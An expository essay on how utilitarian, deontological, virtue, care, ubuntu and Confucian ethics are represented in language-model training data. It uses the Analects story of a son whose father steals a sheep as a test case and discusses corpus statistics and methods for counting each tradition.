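# Utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care, relational and Confucian ethics in language models and their training data

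## The six traditions and how a language model learns them

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, most of it in English and much of it from the web. People ask products built on them, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral advice, including whether to keep a friend's secret or how much to do for an ageing parent. Researchers who study the answers have mostly used three theories from Western philosophy: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. That leaves out other major traditions. Confucian ethics has shaped family and public life in East Asia for more than two thousand years, many African philosophers work from the idea of ubuntu, and care ethics developed within Western philosophy as a criticism of its dominant theories.

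The omission could affect how models behave. If the training text contains a lot of Bentham and Kant and very little Mencius, a model might reason more fluently as a utilitarian than as a Confucian, or reverse a Confucian verdict when someone rewords the question. Western traditions may be underrepresented too. Care ethics, whose founders were American, may also be scarce in the text that models learn from.

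### What each tradition takes as basic

Utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill onwards, take well-being to be the only thing that matters in itself. To judge an act, a utilitarian estimates how it will affect each person's well-being, gives everyone equal weight and adds up the results. The right act is the one with the highest total. Rule utilitarians assess general rules in the same way and tell people to follow the best ones.

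Deontologists hold that an act can be wrong even when it has good results. Immanuel Kant, the most influential of them, held that a person must act only on a policy that everyone could adopt, and must never treat another human being merely as a tool. A lie breaks both rules even when it would do some good. In the twentieth century, W. D. Ross replaced Kant's rules with a list of duties, such as keeping promises, repairing harm and showing gratitude, which people have to weigh against each other when they conflict.

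Virtue ethicists begin with character. They still usually start from Aristotle, who took a flourishing human life as the aim and held that such a life requires settled traits such as honesty, courage and justice. To decide what is right, they ask what a person with those traits and the practical wisdom to see what the situation calls for would do, rather than applying a formula. They consider the person's motive as well as the action.

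Care ethics dates from the early 1980s, with the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. Gilligan objected that Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development undervalued reasoning about relationships. Both started from the fact, seldom discussed by earlier theorists, that every human being begins life wholly dependent on someone else and most people become dependent again. They treat the relation between someone who needs something and someone who can respond as basic. The carer attends to this particular person, works out the need, acts, and then checks whether the help worked. General principles play a small part. The approach can apply well beyond the household. *Computer Science Communities* (Cheong, Leins and Coghlan, 2021), for example, uses it to argue that a professional association of computer scientists has a duty to raise the share of women in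 its fields.

Relational ethicists think that relationships make people who they are, and they judge an act by its effect on those relationships. The leading example is ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of South Africa that means roughly "humanness". It is often expressed in the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. The maxim is imprecise, and in a chapter for Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), the Johannesburg philosopher Thaddeus Metz tried to turn it into a theory of right action precise enough to compare with Kant's.

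Metz looks for the moral principle that best explains a list of twelve moral judgements. Africans and Westerners hold six of them about equally, for instance that it is wrong to steal or to break a promise for a small gain. He takes the other six to be more common in sub-Saharan Africa, for instance that it is wrong to push a policy through over dissent when one could seek consensus, or to make retribution the central aim of criminal justice. He then tests six candidate principles against the list. Respect for dignity, in Kant's sense of respect for free choice, cannot easily explain the preference for reconciliation over retribution. A principle of promoting other people's well-being has the familiar trouble explaining why it is wrong to steal when nobody notices and the theft does some good overall. Self-realisation through community, which Metz considers the dominant reading of ubuntu,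 seems to permit someone who will die without a new kidney to kill for one, because the dead cannot commune with anybody. Even if a defender fixes that problem, the principle still bases my reason to help you on what helping does for me.

The candidate Metz keeps makes harmony basic. He divides harmony into shared identity (people think of themselves as a "we" and coordinate towards common ends) and good-will (they want each other to do well and act for each other's sake). An act is right to the extent that it promotes shared identity grounded on good-will, and wrong to the extent that it fails to do so and encourages division and ill-will. Metz claims only that this principle fits the twelve judgements better than its African rivals do. He leaves open whether it is true and whether it is better than the Western theories. He concedes that it needs restrictions, probably a ban on using division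 and ill-will as a means to later harmony.

Confucian ethics is the tradition of the *Analects*, a collection of the sayings of Confucius (551–479 BCE), and of the *Mencius*, which records the teaching of his most famous follower. Its vocabulary includes *ren* (humaneness), *li* (ritual propriety), *yi* (rightness) and *xiao* (filial devotion). *Confucius' Moral Philosophy on Foundations, Core Values and Contemporary Significance* (Nguyen, 2025) describes the rituals as structured practices through which people acquire respect, restraint and gratitude, and holds that *ren* shows itself in daily dealings with parents and neighbours more than in any abstract principle. A Confucian reaches a verdict by asking what a particular relationship, such as child to parent or minister to ruler, requires of a humane person, and *li* provides much of the answer.

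### A father steals a sheep

All six traditions can be applied to a short exchange in the *Analects* (13.18). A governor boasts to Confucius that a man in his district is so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, a father and son do not disclose each other's wrongdoing, and that uprightness lies in this.

Chinese philosophers have argued over these lines since the early 2000s, and *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep* (Huang, 2017) reviews the dispute. Critics, Liu Qingping first among them, think Confucius put family above honesty, and they trace corruption in Chinese society to that choice. They argue that if every family shielded its thief, no thief would face punishment. Defenders answer that concern for strangers grows from the root of love for one's parents, or that no sensible morality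 demands what most people cannot bear to do. Huang thinks neither answer will persuade the critics, because a diseased root also needs treatment, and because if denouncing one's father is nearly impossible, a son who does it deserves extra praise, which Confucius does not give.

Huang's own solution starts from the word for uprightness, *zhi*, which in early Chinese texts includes straightening what is crooked. An upright son therefore has to try to make his father upright, and he does this by remonstrating with him. In *Analects* 4.18 Confucius tells children to object gently when their parents go wrong and, on Huang's reading, to keep at it until they succeed. A father may listen to a son who has stood by him, but he will resent one who has denounced him. Punishment by the authorities might deter the father from stealing again, but Confucius thought that punishment produces no sense of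 shame. So the son keeps quiet in public to protect the one conversation that could lead his father to return the sheep and reform. He does not obstruct an investigation, though, and the authorities are right to pursue one.

This reading is attractive, but it brings in a good deal from elsewhere. Nothing in 13.18 concerns remonstration or the return of the sheep. The key verb in 4.18, "not go against", has no object in the Chinese. Huang supplies the child's own will to remonstrate, whereas the Han-dynasty commentator Zheng Xuan supplied the parents, which turns the line into advice to give in. Huang takes the limit on obstruction from a hypothetical case in the *Mencius*, where the father of the sage king Shun kills someone and Shun must let his minister make the arrest. But in the same passage Shun gives up his throne and secretly carries his father off to live by the sea, which looks more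 like helping a fugitive than allowing the arrest.

Translators' word choices also slant the case. Pan's *Your Honor, I am Innocent*, written for students of Chinese legal history, says that father and son "conceal" each other's wrongs, while Huang insists on "not disclose". The early Confucians also disagreed among themselves. Xunzi, writing in the third century BCE, counted following righteousness rather than one's father among the great virtues and filial piety at home among the minor ones (*Zi dao*, Chinese Text Project).

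The other five traditions have no canonical ruling on the sheep, so their answers have to be inferred from general principles, and adherents could dispute any of them. A utilitarian would need to know whether the owner will go hungry, whether the father is likely to steal again, and how harsh the penalty is, all of which the story omits. If quiet persuasion gets the sheep back, it is probably better than a prosecution that wrecks a household, but the case for reporting grows stronger if persuasion fails. The thief being the son's own father matters to a utilitarian only through its effects.

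A Kantian will distinguish silence from lying. Nobody has to tell the authorities everything he knows, so the son may perhaps say nothing, but he may not lie if an official asks him directly. Other Kantians are stricter, and Huang records that a prominent Kant scholar joined the Chinese debate on the critics' side. Ross would weigh the son's duty of gratitude to his father against justice to the owner and leave the outcome to judgement.

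Virtue ethicists can cite Aristotle, who thought it worse to wound a father than to wound anyone else, and Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates is astonished to meet a man prosecuting his own father for murder. An Aristotelian would also care why the son speaks up. In a longer ancient version of the sheep story, which Huang retells, the son reports his father, offers to take the punishment himself, and then escapes it by pointing out how trustworthy and filial he has been. Confucius remarks that the man has used a single father to get himself a double reputation. Anyone who judges motives could make that objection without a theory of filial devotion.

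A care ethicist would want to know why the father took the sheep, because hunger, debt and a grudge call for different responses. She would have the son stay with his father, help with whatever drove him to steal and work for the animal's return. Care ethics has more difficulty with the owner. Metz points out that Noddings once held that there is no duty to aid strangers, since no caring relation with them exists yet. In a village the owner is presumably a neighbour, and later care ethicists take a wider view, but the early version gives him only a weak claim.

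On Metz's account of ubuntu, the owner has a strong claim, because the theft has divided two households and the son's silence would leave them divided. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Metz describes a procedure in which everyone sits together until they find a solution, and punishment aims at reconciliation. So the son should probably bring the matter into the open, among the neighbours if not before a magistrate. However, Metz reports that more Africans than Westerners think a person may take goods such as food without consent, so long as he does not overdo it, and adds that this would not count as stealing if the taker needs the goods. If the father was hungry and the owner had sheep to spare, the father may not have stolen at all.

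Adherents of these theories therefore disagree less about what to do than the list suggests. They disagree about whether to tell outsiders at the start (yes for the ubuntu ethicist, no for the Confucian and the care ethicist, and it depends for the others) and whether the son may lie if someone asks. They hardly disagree about talking to the father and getting the sheep back. The care ethicist, the Aristotelian and Huang's Confucian could all give the son the same instructions, but the care ethicist would cite the father's need, the Aristotelian what an honest and loyal man would do, and the Confucian a son's duty to make his father upright.

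### Where one tradition stops and the next begins

Philosophers disagree about how many traditions there are, which is unsurprising given how much they overlap in conduct. Virtue ethics is the obvious Western category for Confucius because of his interest in character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* opens its treatment of Confucian ethics under that heading, with the Way (*dao*), the exemplary person (*junzi*) and *ren* as the key terms. Philip Ivanhoe favours a virtue-ethical reading of both Mencius and the much later Confucian Wang Yangming, according to the *Review of Virtue Ethics and Confucianism at NDPR*.

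Sim (2023) collects several arguments against reading Confucius as a virtue ethicist. One is that if virtue ethics is a theory that competes with deontology and consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism), Confucius cannot have held it, because he did not know of those theories. Another is that his virtues are too bound up with duties and the rules of ritual to form a distinct ethics of virtue. Some sceptics, including Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, conclude that he taught a role ethics, in which a good life consists in living well as someone's daughter, teacher or friend, and there is no separate self behind the roles that has the virtues. Another motive, given by a commenter on the blog post *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, is that classifying the Confucian view as virtue ethics or care ethics would "cheapen its unique value" as an alternative to the European systems.

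The argument from ignorance seems weak, since Aristotle had not heard of Kant or Bentham either, and nobody denies that he had a virtue ethics for that reason. The point about ritual and duty is harder to answer. Defenders of the virtue reading reply that a trait can be a virtue even if people can develop and exercise it only within relationships. If they are right, the two camps may disagree less about what Confucius taught than about how broadly to define "virtue".

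A similar dispute concerns whether care ethics is a form of virtue ethics. Michael Slote and Raja Halwani argue that it is, because caring well takes lasting dispositions of attention and sympathy, and such dispositions are virtues. They also argue that virtue ethics can supply what care ethics seems to lack, such as an account of justice and of when devotion goes wrong. Noddings and Virginia Held disagree because they locate the value of care in the relation between two people, and by that measure a warm disposition fails if it leaves the other person's need unmet. Held adds that care is also work, which a society can divide unfairly even when every carer has an admirable character. The case that Cheong and colleagues make about a professional association fits Held's view better than Slote's, since it concerns an organisation's policies and reporting and has little to do with anyone's temperament.

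Ubuntu is also hard to separate from the other traditions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The African Ethic of Ubuntu* (2019) notes that it resembles Aristotle's ethics, but that Aristotle thought people could realise themselves partly through solitary activities such as contemplation, whereas on many sub-Saharan views they can do so only through others. Futter, in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, objects that if ubuntu is a virtue concept, searching for a principle of right action will distort it. The interpretations Metz rejects came from serious philosophers and judges, who had read ubuntu as something close to Kantian dignity, utilitarian welfare or Aristotelian flourishing.

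A researcher who counts texts by tradition has to decide how to classify the *Analects*. If she files it under virtue ethics, that tradition's count grows and Confucian ethics may not appear in the results at all. If she counts only pages that use the phrase "Confucian ethics", she misses the folk tales and family advice that teach Confucian ideas without naming them. Classifying a model's answers is no easier. If a test sorts answers into utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical ones, and a model tells the son to keep quiet and talk to his father, the answer will probably be classed as virtue ethics, whether the model drew on Aristotle, Noddings or Mencius. To tell these sources apart, the tester needs cases where the traditions lead to different verdicts, or has to score the model's reasons. A tester who wants to mark "the Confucian answer" as correct must also first decide whether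 that answer has the son hide the theft or merely decline to report it.

### Care ethics and the Care foundation

Moral Foundations Theory is another source of confusion. Many studies of morality in language models use this psychological theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed to describe what human moral judgements respond to. It contains no advice about what to do. The usual version has five foundations: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. A recent revision splits Fairness into equality and proportionality. Care and Fairness tend to go together, as do the other three.

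The Care foundation is sensitivity to suffering and harm, whether the victim is a stranger or a father. Care ethics is a view about how to respond to particular people who depend on us. In the sheep case, the owner's loss and any beating that awaits the father both engage the Care foundation, but the son's refusal to denounce his father would probably register as Loyalty or Authority. So a care ethicist's answer might score low on Care, while a utilitarian answer that discusses only harm might score high.

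Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the foundations in models' internal activity. In one Llama model, the features that lined up with Care fell into clusters for physical suffering and for emotional distress. The kind of care at issue is therefore about harm, not about who is responsible for whom.

### Two routes into a model

Developers train a language model in two stages, and the model can learn an ethical tradition in either. In pretraining, it learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text that nobody has marked as right or wrong. It can pick up Kant's ethics from philosophy pages and something close to them from thousands of forum arguments in which people complain that someone used them. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers and often on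 written principles. Here it can learn a tradition from the wording of a principle or from the habits of the people who compare the answers, even if none of them thinks of it as a theory.

Yu and colleagues give some idea of what each stage contributes. They compared seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) before and after post-training. For each foundation, they fed in short scenarios, averaged each model's internal activity, and subtracted the average for a contrasting set of scenarios. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. They then fed in Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far along that direction each post fell.

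Yu and colleagues report that before any post-training, all 35 combinations of model and moral foundation showed a detectable separation between posts on that foundation and other text. Some of the separations may be slight. In every case, a relevant post had a more than 55 per cent chance of scoring above an irrelevant one, where guessing would give 50. Post-training then sharpened the Care direction in Llama-3.1-8B but blurred all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Text prediction alone seems to be enough for a model to tell some moral concerns apart, and later training alters the result in ways that depend on the developer. A model's weakness in some tradition could therefore come from post-training rather than the corpus. These findings cover only the detection of foundations, and a model that can detect talk of authority may still be far from able to reason within a tradition as Mencius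 did.

### One hypothesis, three links

The worry about thin training data is really a chain of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about corpus share is that the training text contains far more of some traditions than of others, measured by name or by content. Researchers can check this by counting, at least in collections that developers have made public. The claim could be false for some pairs of traditions. For example, translations, commentaries and encyclopaedia entries might give Confucius a larger share than Noddings, even in English.

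The claim about reasoning is that models reason differently within the traditions that are scarcer in their training data. A model asked to reason as a Confucian might repeat stock phrases about harmony and leave out remonstration, or reach a utilitarian verdict and express it in Confucian vocabulary. Researchers can test for this without knowing what is in the corpus, by asking a model for a judgement within a named tradition and checking its reasons against that tradition's texts.

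According to the stability claim, judgements within the scarcer traditions change more often when nothing morally relevant has changed. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict reverses between two versions of the same case. If the sheep becomes a goat, the son's duty should stay the same. But which changes are morally relevant depends partly on the tradition. If the father becomes a stranger and the effects stay the same, a utilitarian should give the same answer, but a Confucian should not. Huang cites Lao Siguang's comparison with workers who move stones. Treating them fairly means asking more of the strong than of the weak, and in the same way an upright person treats a father's theft differently from a stranger's. A tester who counts that difference as a flip will find Confucian ethics unstable because of how the test is designed.

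Any of the three claims could hold without the next. A few good copies of the *Mencius* might be enough for a model to reason competently from it. A model might reason about ubuntu in an unusual but consistent way. Instability could also have a cause other than scarcity. Specialists disagree about what the son in *Analects* 13.18 should do, so a model that wavers between hiding his father's theft and quietly pressing for the sheep's return may have learned their debate accurately.

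## How much of each tradition is in the training data

Nobody appears to have published a count of ethical traditions in any of the public collections of training text, such as Dolma, DCLM, FineWeb and The Pile. There is no published figure for the percentage of Dolma that is Kantian or Confucian, or for the number of its documents that discuss ubuntu as an ethic. Researchers can search these collections, so the claim that models are trained on far more Bentham than Mencius ought to be easy to check.

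Evidence on how much of the training data reflects each moral tradition is mostly indirect, because traditions are harder to recognise than a text's source or spelling. Researchers can identify a news outlet by its web address and check American spellings against a list. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of 118 million articles from state media, finds that state outlets supply between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent of the pages in the English FineWeb's crawls from 2013 to 2015 and from 2019 to 2020. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six corpora, including Dolma, for a bias towards American English.

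### Languages and places

Most large models are trained partly on Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of the public web. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the archive leaves out pages that require a login. It therefore misses a lot of social media, and presumably much of the ordinary talk in which people advise each other about their parents and friends.

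*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below divides one by the other.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
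| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has the largest share, but Japanese and German are more overrepresented relative to their shares of speakers. English's share is higher when websites are counted instead of pages, at 49.5 per cent in August 2026 according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Developers can skew the mixture further when they choose what to train on. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that English made up 93 per cent of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. English is the first language of only about 5 per cent of people.

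These percentages also depend on the unit, and Chinese looks scarcer when measured in bytes than in words. *FineWeb2* (2025), a companion to FineWeb for languages other than English, contains about 589 billion words of Russian and 544 billion of Mandarin. But the Russian text takes up 5.82 terabytes on disk and the Mandarin only 2.42, largely because a Chinese word usually needs just one or two characters.

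The origin of web text is harder to find out. Common Crawl assigns many pages to continents by the country endings of their addresses, such as .za for South Africa, but it cannot place addresses ending in .com or .net. In its March 2025 archive, 55 per cent of addresses had generic endings and 42 per cent had country endings, so the origin of more than half is unknown.

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, looked at what the text is about instead. They used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of training and test data by topic, type of cultural content and places discussed. Among English passages with cultural content and a place label in CulturaX, a multilingual pretraining corpus, the United States accounted for 18 per cent, India for 8 per cent and the United Kingdom for 4 per cent. So English text is not necessarily Western. A Johannesburg newspaper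 column on ubuntu or a Singapore school's page on filial piety may well be in English.

### Academic philosophy and its reference works

Academic philosophy's share of the training data is hard to estimate from figures like these. Sahu and colleagues labelled about 13 per cent of their pretraining sample as humanities and arts, a much wider category than philosophy. They took 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, so the sample does not have the proportions of any real corpus. They also dropped documents longer than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and philosophy articles are usually longer than that.

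Reference works give a clearer idea of which theories a reader of English-language philosophy will meet. *How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) describes deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics as the three schools of the standard textbook introduction. For *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts*, Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) wanted a reference work that covered all three at similar length, and found only one that met their criteria, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its three entries run from 12,801 to 13,259 words. The *Encyclopedia of Ethics* has about 1,600 words on consequentialism and 4,700 on virtue ethics. *Britannica* gives consequentialism and deontology two paragraphs each and leaves the rest to a general article, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has no separate entry on deontology. Even the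 best-known Western theories could therefore have quite different shares in corpora that include different encyclopaedias.

Albayrakoglu and Aydin counted philosophers' names in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entries on virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, but did not look up care ethics, ubuntu or Confucian ethics. The virtue ethics entry mentions Aristotle 20 times and Hume 14 times, the deontology entry mentions Kant 18 times, and the consequentialism entry mentions Mill 12 times. All the philosophers they list are Western, and all except Aristotle and Kant wrote in English. A partial list of names from three articles is weak evidence of how much English-language philosophers cite work in other languages, but it suggests that these three entries contain little of it. The site also has a long, separate entry on Chinese ethics, so a corpus that includes the whole site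 will contain Confucian material too.

Claims about how much African ethics is in the training data are mainly assertions. *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts the extensive work of Western thinkers, from Plato to Robert Nozick, with how little of the African tradition has been written down. This is plausible, particularly for books, but the paper gives no count.

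### How to count with a searchable index

The most direct way to measure a topic's share of web pages is to read a random sample. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) sampled pages with known probabilities, using the list of pages that Common Crawl publishes for every crawl. A topic's share also depends on which pages are counted. In that paper's data, only 58 per cent of 194.9 billion page captures between January 2019 and August 2026 yielded at least 500 characters of clean text, so a topic's share of readable pages could be 1.7 times its share of all pages. Reading random pages is impractical for rare topics, however. If one page in 100,000 concerned the ethics of ubuntu (an invented figure), a sample of 10,000 pages would probably contain none.

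Infini-gram, a searchable index that covers Dolma, avoids this problem by returning the number of times a phrase occurs. A researcher would look up the names and technical terms of each tradition and read a random sample of the passages found. She would then multiply each total by the proportion of sampled passages that were about the tradition.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, did something similar for food and clothing. They had OLMo-7B, a model trained on Dolma, complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears. Then they searched Dolma for documents that link, say, miso soup with Japan. A document counted if the two terms occurred within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model can take in at once, and it mentioned Japan at least as often as all other cultures combined.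 If it mentioned Japan less often than that, but at least half as often as the others combined, the two terms had to be within two sentences of each other.

A researcher could adapt these rules for ethics. For example, a document that contains "ubuntu" might count as a document about the ethical tradition if words such as "personhood", "dignity" and "community" outnumber words such as "Linux", "server" and "install". The researcher would still have to read a sample of documents to find out how often the rule misclassifies them.

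The food study also gives a reason to measure how often each tradition appears in the training data. Li and colleagues found that the model had evidently memorised more dishes and garments from cultures mentioned more often in Dolma, and none from some rarely mentioned cultures. Frequency seems to matter for facts of this kind in one fairly small model. The finding may not carry over to ethical reasoning, because reasoning as a Confucian would takes more than recalling that *xiao* is associated with China.

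### A name can mean something else

Ubuntu is also a popular computer operating system, and most web pages that contain the word are probably about installing or repairing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index contains a million uses of "ubuntu". The researcher reads 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 4 concern the ethical tradition. She then estimates that 2 per cent of all the uses, or 20,000, concern it.

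With only 4 relevant passages out of 200, chance plays a large part in the estimate. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the true total could plausibly lie between roughly 5,000 and 50,000. If care ethics had 15,000 clear uses in the same corpus, a researcher could not tell which of the two traditions was scarcer. Reading 2,000 passages and finding 40 relevant ones would narrow the interval to about 1.4 to 2.7 per cent, but would take ten times as much work.

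Terms associated with the other traditions also have unrelated meanings, to different degrees. "Utilitarian" often describes furniture, and "mill" usually refers to a building. "Duty of care" is a term in negligence law. "Confucius" appears in the name of language institutes run by the Chinese government and in a genre of jokes. A researcher who corrects for mentions of the Ubuntu operating system but not for utilitarian furniture will overstate how common utilitarianism is relative to ubuntu ethics.

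### A tradition can travel without its name

Counting philosophers' names in training data misses text that conveys their ideas without naming them. A Chinese novel in which a daughter gives up a job abroad to nurse her father conveys filial duty without mentioning Confucius. An advice columnist who tells a reader to find out what her widowed neighbour needs, bring it, and call again next week is close to Noddings's care ethics, though the columnist may never have heard of Noddings.

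A count based on names misses utilitarian and Kantian text as well. People weigh costs against benefits in hospital budgets and transport plans, and they insist on their rights in complaints to landlords, mostly without naming a philosopher. So the total undercount matters less than whether it is worse for some traditions than for others. Nobody has measured this, but I expect the undercount to be worst for care ethics, because its name is recent and academic while the practice is widespread.

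A researcher who wants to find ethical ideas in text that doesn't name their tradition needs people or a model to classify the content, and both had difficulty with a similar task in a study by Sahu and colleagues. Three human annotators sorted English passages by type of cultural content, and their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The labelling model's agreement with the human majority was 0.27 on the English passages and 0.11 on text in traditional Chinese characters. The model and the human majority agreed almost perfectly, at 0.94, on whether English passages had a geographical setting. Deciding whether an unnamed idea in a family story is Confucian, care-ethical or just kind is surely more like classifying cultural content than identifying a geographical setting.

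### Text about a theory is not reasoning within it

Much of the text in encyclopaedia entries on ethical theories is comparisons, objections and history. When Albayrakoglu and Aydin cut their three Stanford entries down to what each theory itself claims, they removed 47 per cent of the words on consequentialism, 64 per cent of those on deontology and 71 per cent of those on virtue ethics. The virtue ethics entry names Mill 9 times, so anyone who searched for "Mill" to measure utilitarian content would wrongly count part of that entry.

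These percentages do not measure how much of an entry concerns rival theories, because Albayrakoglu and Aydin also deleted headings, citations, proper names and references to religion, and reduced each multi-step argument to its conclusion. Keeping only the conclusions suits their purpose of comparing what theories assert, but it removes the most useful part for someone interested in how a model learns to reason. For example, a passage that works through whether a promise to a dying friend still binds is worth keeping for its reasoning, even if its conclusion is a simple yes.

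McKenna and Tshuma (2026) similarly argue in *Insidious by Design* that models can produce text about African thinkers on request but not from within those thinkers' outlook, so that the communal person of ubuntu appears only as an "exoticised Other". Their study is small and exploratory, with 112 prompts to four chatbots, most asking for stories about named characters and a few asking about economic development. They infer what the training data is like from other scholars' work instead of examining it. Their distinction is still useful when measuring how much of a tradition is in a corpus. A thousand tourist pages that translate "ubuntu" as "I am because we are" would raise the word's count but offer a model almost nothing about how to settle a quarrel between neighbours.

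A researcher measuring each tradition's share would also have to classify the web's many debates about Western theories. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a debate page on utilitarianism was among the sources most often matched to models' English answers, well ahead of a teaching page on feminist ethics. One side of any such debate opposes the theory, so whether the page adds to utilitarianism's share depends on whether the researcher counts mentions, arguments or endorsements.

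### Does little Chinese text mean little Confucian ethics?

Models could still see a lot of Confucian ethics even though the figure for Chinese is only 5.6 per cent, because a small percentage of the web is a great deal of text. The non-English collection FineWeb2 has 544 billion words of Mandarin, which could hold every surviving Confucian classic and its commentaries many times over. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented multilingual model, lists Mandarin at 12.7 per cent of FineWeb2's documents, Japanese at 8.2 and Korean at 1.3. Confucian ideas also have a long history in Japan and Korea, so more than a fifth of the documents are in languages that might convey them.

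Chinese text may also be lower in quality than its volume suggests. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, sampled Chinese Common Crawl text from six years and classified its frequent character strings with the help of web searches. They labelled 80 per cent of the 2026 text as "polluted", meaning pornography, gambling, gaming, video spam or meaningless fragments. Pornography alone made up 69 per cent. The polluted share was 35 per cent in 2024, so it varies widely between snapshots.

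Zhang and colleagues calculated their percentages over strings of at least three Chinese characters, so this figure does not mean four pages in five. Most ordinary Chinese words have only one or two characters. The Confucian terms *ren*, *li*, *yi* and *xiao* have one each, so they are not counted on their own. Spam uses long stock phrases, so it probably makes up a larger share of the total than it would if every word counted.

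The quality of the Chinese text in a corpus also depends on how it was collected and filtered. Zhang and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the Chinese strings they counted in OSCAR, a broad multilingual web corpus, were polluted. The figure was under 1 per cent in five collections whose makers had concentrated on Chinese, chosen trusted sources or filtered for quality. If two developers both report that 5 per cent of their data is Chinese, one developer's Chinese text could therefore be mostly spam and the other's mostly news, encyclopaedias and fiction.

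Clean Chinese text need not be Confucian either. Much of it will concern phones, football and exam results, and some of it criticises Confucius, as Liu Qingping does for his view that a son should cover up his father's theft of a sheep. An English-only training set would still include Confucian ethics in translations and commentaries, mostly as a subject of study, but it would lack stories that leave filial duty unexplained because their readers already accept it.

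The share of Chinese text is thus weak evidence of how much the training data discusses Confucian ethics by name, and somewhat better evidence of how much it expresses Confucian ideas without naming them. Searching a cleaned Chinese corpus for *xiao* (filial piety) and reading a sample of the results would be a more direct test, though the character also appears in personal names and in the ordinary expression for wearing mourning.

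### What would a fair share be?

If someone produced reliable counts, they would show unequal shares, and a critic would still have to explain why that was wrong. Equal shares, the most obvious standard, depend on how many traditions are counted. With six, each gets a sixth, but if Slote is right that care ethics is a form of virtue ethics, there are five and each gets a fifth. Counting Mencius and Xunzi as separate traditions would give Confucian ethics two shares instead of one. Equality would also be odd in practice. Confucian ethics is so much older than care ethics that a developer could probably equalise them only by discarding most of the Confucian text, repeating the care ethics text or generating artificial text.

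Another possibility is to match each tradition's share of the web. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Common Crawl Foundation*, a quarterly update, that the dataset should represent the open web in language, community and culture. That aim is sensible for an archive but less appealing as a standard for training a model in ethics, since the people with the most time, money and bandwidth write the most pages.

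Matching the mix of traditions in a corpus to the opinions of philosophers would avoid that bias but introduce another. Jin and colleagues cite a survey, published in 2014, in which 26 per cent of professional philosophers favoured deontology, 24 per cent consequentialism and 18 per cent virtue ethics. Nearly a third chose none of these, and the figures are old. More importantly, the survey covers only one profession, and a corpus matched to it would underrepresent any tradition that philosophers had neglected to read.

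Matching training data to the world's population would add Chinese and Arabic text, since each language's share of web pages is less than half its speakers' share of the population. This is harder to do for ethical traditions, because one person can draw on several. A nurse in Seoul may honour her parents as a Confucian would, allocate beds as a utilitarian would and hold views about human rights, so it is unclear which tradition she should count towards.

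I think it is better to ask whether a model was trained on enough text from a tradition to reason competently within it. By this standard, it would be fair for utilitarianism to have fifty times as much text as ubuntu, provided there was enough good ubuntu text. But nobody knows how much is enough. Sahu and colleagues make this point about cultural data in general, and the amount probably depends on what a model can learn from neighbouring traditions.

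Their experiments suggest that labelling cultural text matters as well as its quantity. They took a finished model with 3.35 billion parameters and trained it further on only the culturally relevant 15 per cent of a large set of instructions, which raised its score on a test of social norms by 0.2 percentage points. In a separate experiment, they trained an unfinished version of the model on the whole set, with labels giving each example's topic, place and type of cultural content. It scored 8 points higher than the same model trained without the labels, with no additional cultural text. The two results are not strictly comparable because the experiments started from different versions of the model.

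A standard for how much data is enough would also have to cover post-training. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65 per cent of their pretraining sample, 12 per cent of a widely used instruction dataset and under 1 per cent of a dataset for training models to reason. Part of the drop comes from the growing share of mathematics and code, and part may come from labelling whole documents in the pretraining sample but only users' prompts in the other two. Within humanities and arts alone, the share with cultural content still fell from 88 per cent in the pretraining sample to 49 per cent in the instruction dataset.

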